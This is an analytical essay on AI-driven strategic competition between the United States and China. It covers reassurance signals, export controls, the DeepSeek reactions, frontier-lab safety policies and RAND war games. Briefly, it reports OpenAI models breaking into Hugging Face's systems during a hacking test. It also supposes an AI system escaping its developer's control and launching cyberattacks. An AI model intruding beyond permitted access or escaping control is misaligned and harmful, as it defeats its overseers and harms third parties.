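A state with an AI lead could try to convince its rivals that it will not use that lead to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. Patell and Guest define restraint as not threatening the survival of other countries, even if powerful AI made that easy, and they call such a threat "trampling".

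Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that trust need not be complete. A rival would attack only if it thought it likely enough that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States would gain one, and that it would use the advantage for trampling. If the rival puts these chances at 80, 70 and 60 per cent, the chance of all three is 34 per cent. If L is 100, s is 0.5 and c is 15, an attack is worthwhile when the combined chance is more than 30 per cent. Lowering the last chance to 50 per cent reduces the combined chance to 28 per cent, which is enough to prevent the attack.

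A promise alone will not reassure rivals much, because an aggressive leader could make the same promise. The United States would need to send a costly signal, one that an aggressive state would be unwilling to send. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. International relations scholars call this tying hands. Other signals involve an immediate sacrifice, such as giving up a useful weapon, or sacrifices over many years.

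Advanced AI creates two obstacles to such signals. First, it can shift power, which increases what a state gains by breaking a promise. If a state would lose 10 by breaking its promise and gain 5 by dominating a rival, the promise is credible. If AI raises the gain to 200, an aggressive state can make the promise, wait until it has the advantage and then break it. Second, the penalty may shrink. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries can punish the United States only if they still have the power to do so.

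The other obstacle is that intentions change. Most theories of signalling assume that a state is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way. But governments lose elections and leaders change their minds, perhaps because of the power they have gained. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a restrained leadership becomes aggressive or is replaced by an aggressive one, the chance that it stays restrained for ten years is 35 per cent. A rival could therefore believe everything the present government says and still want to attack.

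Patell and Guest answer these obstacles with what they call a foreclosure guarantee, an action after which trampling would be difficult or impossible. One example is a system that works only with a rival's consent. Such a guarantee does not depend on the leader's good intentions or fear of a penalty. But it may require technology that does not yet exist, and the rival has to be sure that the leader has no second system without the restriction. Their more speculative mechanisms include escrow arrangements and automatic degradation. Measures that could start sooner include instructing AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty and changing who can authorise the models' military use. A later government could reverse many of these measures, so they would work best in combination and with a rival that was already unsure whether to attack.

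Reassurance is also harder because companies, not the government, are building the most advanced American systems. A government cannot promise much on behalf of a company it does not control, and rivals may not distinguish between the two. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. These military researchers consistently treated the company's capabilities as part of American state power. A company could therefore provoke a foreign government without any decision by its own government.

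### Resilience, mutual restraint and agreement before deployment

In case reassurance fails, a state can also prepare for its rival to react or succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It does not propose winning the race or slowing it down. In the preventive-attack condition, a resilient industry lowers an attacker's chance of success. Countermeasures reduce what the United States would lose by falling behind, so it too would have less reason to attack.

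This strategy works whether AGI arrives soon, late or never, and it does not require a rival's cooperation. But it is expensive, and Mueller notes elsewhere that an attacker can target whatever weak points remain. It also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. A rival that relied on sabotage to protect itself could see American defences as preparation for a bid for dominance, much as Soviet leaders might have seen a missile defence as preparation for a first strike.

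Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, favours mutual restraint, in which each state limits what it does with AI on the understanding that the other will do the same. This is easier to accept politically than a one-sided promise, and each side can respond to a breach by ending its own restraint. But that threat works only while the two sides are fairly equal, because a state that can win outright, like one of Fearon's gunslingers, need not fear retaliation.

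The leader therefore has the most to offer before it deploys a decisive system. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 90 to the leader and 10 to its rival, while sabotage would leave them with 40 and 30. The rival prefers sabotage. A promise to give it 35 after deployment is not credible, because by then the leader could keep 90. But if the leader hands over benefits worth 35 beforehand and cannot take them back, it keeps 65 and the rival has no reason to attack, so both do better than they would after sabotage.

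Finding something suitable to hand over is difficult. Chips or copies of a model would be valuable, but they could help the rival build a decisive system of its own. Medicines and other civilian products of AI are safer to share but may be worth too little to a government that fears for its survival. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty included a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology, but that bargain did not have to compensate them for the risk of permanent domination.

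An agreement could also limit what both sides build, so they would not need to divide the gains from a decisive system. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests common safety and security standards, with rewards such as early access to the commercial benefits of AI. Penalties for violations would escalate from chip restrictions to trade sanctions and, in extreme cases, military action. He distinguishes such enforcement from a preventive attack without agreed rules, because a state would know in advance what it must not do. Agreed rules would answer the objection that MAIM has no clear threshold, provided inspectors could tell when a state had broken them.

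The agreement would also have to come early. Developers can use their models before releasing them, so a deal made only after a public release could be too late to prevent a shift in power. But the earlier the two sides negotiate, the less they know about who is ahead and how much a lead is worth. That uncertainty could help, because a state that does not know whether it will win has a reason to accept limits on the winner. It could also delay an agreement, since each side may hope to bargain later from a stronger position.

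## How states and companies have answered AI advances so far

Governments and companies have been reacting to one another's AI advances for about a decade. These cases show how quickly rivals respond and how hard it is to prove what a government was responding to. But none of the advances gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, so we can't tell from them how a rival would respond to one that did.

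### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. That July, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

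Ke Jie's defeat came only two months before the State Council's plan, probably too late to have prompted it, since governments rarely draft a national strategy that quickly. Lee Sedol's defeat, 16 months before the plan, could have prompted it. The Chinese military researchers in Xiao's 2025 study, which Patell and Guest cite, saw AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, but they did not write the plan.

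The plan also had other likely causes. Chinese ministries had issued a three-year programme for AI in May 2016, and officials must have begun work on that programme before the match in March or very soon after. The Obama administration published an AI strategy that October. The Chinese plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan a year for the country's core AI industry by 2030, so economic growth was one of its aims. AlphaGo probably brought the plan more attention and money, but China would very likely have adopted something similar anyway.

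### Chip controls and Chinese countermeasures

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. Like a preventive attack, the restrictions were meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and they did not respond to a Chinese deployment. China's countermeasures are therefore evidence of how a state responds when a rival denies it a capability, which may differ from how it responds when a rival deploys one.

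| American measure | Chinese response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first broad controls on AI chips | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | 9 weeks |
| 17 October 2023: tighter limits on AI chips | Licences for exports of graphite, used in batteries | 3 days |
| 2 December 2024: controls on advanced memory chips and about 140 more companies | Ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony | 1 day |
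| 29 September 2025: controls extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Broad controls on rare earths, including those for some chips and military AI | 10 days |
| 16 November 2026: licences for AI chips sent to five other countries | Warning of countermeasures | 1 day |

A detailed export rule takes more than a day to draft, so China must have prepared some of these measures in advance. They can still be reactions, because the government chose when to use them. The cause is less clear for the licences that China imposed on gallium and germanium in July 2023. They came nine months after the first American controls but only three days after the Netherlands announced limits on its exports of chipmaking machines, so China may have been responding to either country or both.

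The exchange of autumn 2025 ended with concessions on both sides, as the dispute over the SS-20 did. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, then met Xi on 30 October, and each government suspended its newest controls for a year. Each side could easily check the other's compliance, because its own companies would soon notice if the goods or licences did not arrive.

China's drive to make its own chips is harder to attribute to the American export controls of 2022, because its national chip investment fund began in 2014. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan that year, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The third round was 69 per cent larger than the second, and the second was 47 per cent larger than the first, but both came after a five-year gap. The controls may therefore have made the third round larger without bringing it forward.

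Chinese AI companies had preferred chips from the American company Nvidia, but once they could no longer count on getting them, they had a reason to help Chinese suppliers improve. The Chinese government pushed them further in September 2025, when, according to the Financial Times, it told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

The latest American rule on chip exports shows how one round of controls leads to another. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it was meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

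### Washington and Silicon Valley after DeepSeek

Chinese developers also tried to offset the controls by doing more with the chips they could get. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits. It put the cost at under $6 million, though this covered only the final training run. It released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day, a record for any company at the time (Dodge and Hochberg, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, 2026).

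On 21 January, the day after DeepSeek released R1, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. Nobody could have arranged the plan overnight, so its timing is not evidence that it was a response to DeepSeek.

A better candidate for a response to DeepSeek is the American decision in April 2025 to require licences for the H20, another chip that Nvidia sold in China. Officials under President Biden had already discussed restricting it, so DeepSeek's success may have hastened the decision without being its only cause. In July the government agreed to let sales resume, so if alarm at DeepSeek was behind the restriction, its effect on policy was brief.

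The evidence for a reaction is stronger at OpenAI. On 27 January its chief executive, Sam Altman, called DeepSeek's model impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Altman was saying directly that a rival's deployment had changed his company's timetable, although he also had an interest in reassuring investors. In August 2025 OpenAI released two language models that anyone could download, its first since 2019. DeepSeek's R1 could already be downloaded, but so could Meta's models, so R1 was only part of the pressure on OpenAI.

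### Mythos, Astra and the US–China dialogue

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three weeks later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

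The announcement named neither model. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the talks, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The article connects the announcement with weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Those calls may have been partly a response to the new models, which would make the models an indirect cause of the announcement.

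The United States and China were already discussing AI before Mythos and Astra. The two governments first held talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Mythos and Astra may have given both governments a stronger reason to want a channel for communicating about incidents, because a cyberattack by an AI system that had escaped its developer's control could look like an attack by a state.

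The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described similar worries on 10 November, saying the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods would help each side tell whether its own models were dangerous without revealing how good they were.

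After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the account by Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. The American version extends the 2024 agreement well beyond nuclear weapons. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an outsider who sees a drone attack cannot tell whether a person considered the decision, approved it in a second or had no part in it.

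Neither government offered to limit its own AI. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls again. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said he would not allow "globalist regulation" to control or stifle the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, which would give developing countries an alternative to costly Western systems. This could be a response to American companies that restrict access to their best models. But China had already proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025, nine months before Mythos, so the BRICS proposal probably extends an existing policy.

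### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were in such a race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Technology companies do much of the lobbying that relies on this story, and they gain from weaker regulation if the government believes it.

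China's behaviour gives their argument some further support. In 2025 Beijing discouraged its companies from buying some of Nvidia's advanced chips, although a government determined to reach superintelligence first would want every one it could get. It apparently cared more about long-term independence than about speed. DeepSeek also published its models, which a secret national programme would be unlikely to do with its best work.

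CSIS's *Red Kraken* treats Xi's July 2026 speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. The remarks that The Daily Jagran quotes are milder. Xi said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and called for international cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg would not be reassured, because they think China supports international rules to slow down the United States while cheating on them itself. But their evidence is mostly about trade agreements and other countries' breaches of arms treaties, so it bears more on whether to trust a Chinese promise than on whether China is building superintelligence.

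Some Chinese companies do aim to build artificial superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that this was the company's ultimate goal, and it had already planned to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years. An American official might not distinguish a company's ambition from a national programme, just as Chinese military researchers did not with AlphaGo.

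The main weakness in Rendall and colleagues' case is that a state with a secret programme to reach superintelligence first would also avoid talking about it. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that China has such a programme at 30 per cent. If China's public behaviour would be 90 per cent likely without a programme and 45 per cent likely with one, the chance falls to about 18 per cent, which is still a substantial risk. A shortage of chips could also make a government that wanted to race look like one that did not.

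Rendall and colleagues' claim is more convincing about what China is doing now than about what it would do after an American breakthrough. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief in a race takes hold. They add that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell the powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

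### How companies respond to each other

The clearest case of one company's AI deployment provoking another began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had shown a similar system, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it widely. CNBC reported that in December 2022 the head of Google's AI research told staff that the company had to be more careful than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. The same month, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to some users in March. Google already had the technology, so ChatGPT mainly changed when Google chose to release it.

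Some developers have written possible reactions to rivals into their safety policies. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce it publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

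Anthropic included a similar clause in its October 2024 policy, writing that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but it did not promise to stay above the competitor's level. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework made some of its measures depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

These clauses assume that one careless release makes everyone else's caution less useful. That is reasonable for misuse, because a terrorist who can already get instructions for a weapon from one model gains little from a second unprotected one. It is a poor assumption for loss of control, because each poorly controlled system is a separate danger. If two such systems each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 per cent.

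OpenAI's last condition at least limits how far standards could fall. Suppose companies score their safeguards from 0 to 100, OpenAI is at 80 and a competitor releases a dangerous model at 40. OpenAI and a third company with the same rule could each go down to 41, but not below 40. Without that condition, each company could cite the last one's reduction as a reason to go lower still. The clause also requires OpenAI to confirm the facts, which is easier for a public release than for a model that a competitor uses only internally, so it depends on what companies can find out about each other.

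According to Semafor, Anthropic's new policy in February 2026 dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was adjusting to a market in which it expected others to continue whether or not it stopped, rather than answering any one release.

The change makes restraint depend on being ahead. A developer with a nine-month lead can pause for six months and still be first, but one with a two-month lead cannot. If every developer followed the same rule, nobody would pause in a close race, when the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the strongest temptation to cut safety. But companies sometimes hold back for other reasons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own safety tests, although it had close competitors.

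Companies can also match each other's precautions. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

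Altman presented the pledge as a response to Anthropic's, but OpenAI also had its own reason to accept more scrutiny. In July, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI might have made some other concession to outside oversight even without Amodei's essay.

Admitting outside evaluators was also the easiest of Amodei's three steps for other companies to match, because a company can do it without slowing down. Merely promising to admit them is as weak a signal as a state's promise of restraint. A company would send a stronger signal by giving outsiders access to unreleased models and letting them publish their findings.

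### RAND's exercises

Since no government has yet faced a rival on the verge of AGI, RAND has asked people to act out the situation. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the senior officials who advise an American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The group discusses options its staff has prepared and recommends a response.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants first learned that American intelligence agencies had discovered a Chinese programme to spend $200 billion and achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second part, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

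The participants' recommendations depended on what they thought was at stake. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and discussed giving AI companies access to classified data.

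Both the Chinese timetable and the American company's announcement rested on technical judgements that the officials in the game could not easily check. Participants also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such claims were true.

The exercise is weak evidence for the theory that stakes and verifiability shape a rival's response. A participant who already distrusted China might have settled on an aggressive policy and then exaggerated the value of being first to justify it. Participants also knew that nobody would suffer if they were wrong. They played only Americans, so the exercise can't show how Chinese leaders would react to an American programme, or how either side would respond to the other's next move.

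The number of runs matters more than the number of people, because members of a group influence one another. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports 119 participants in ten runs of a different scenario, about an AI-designed virus. If the groups in "Two Moonshots" were about as large, some 70 people took part, but they produced only six group discussions. All six groups received the report of a Chinese programme, so RAND would need to run the same exercise with groups that had not received it to find out how much the report changed the recommendations.
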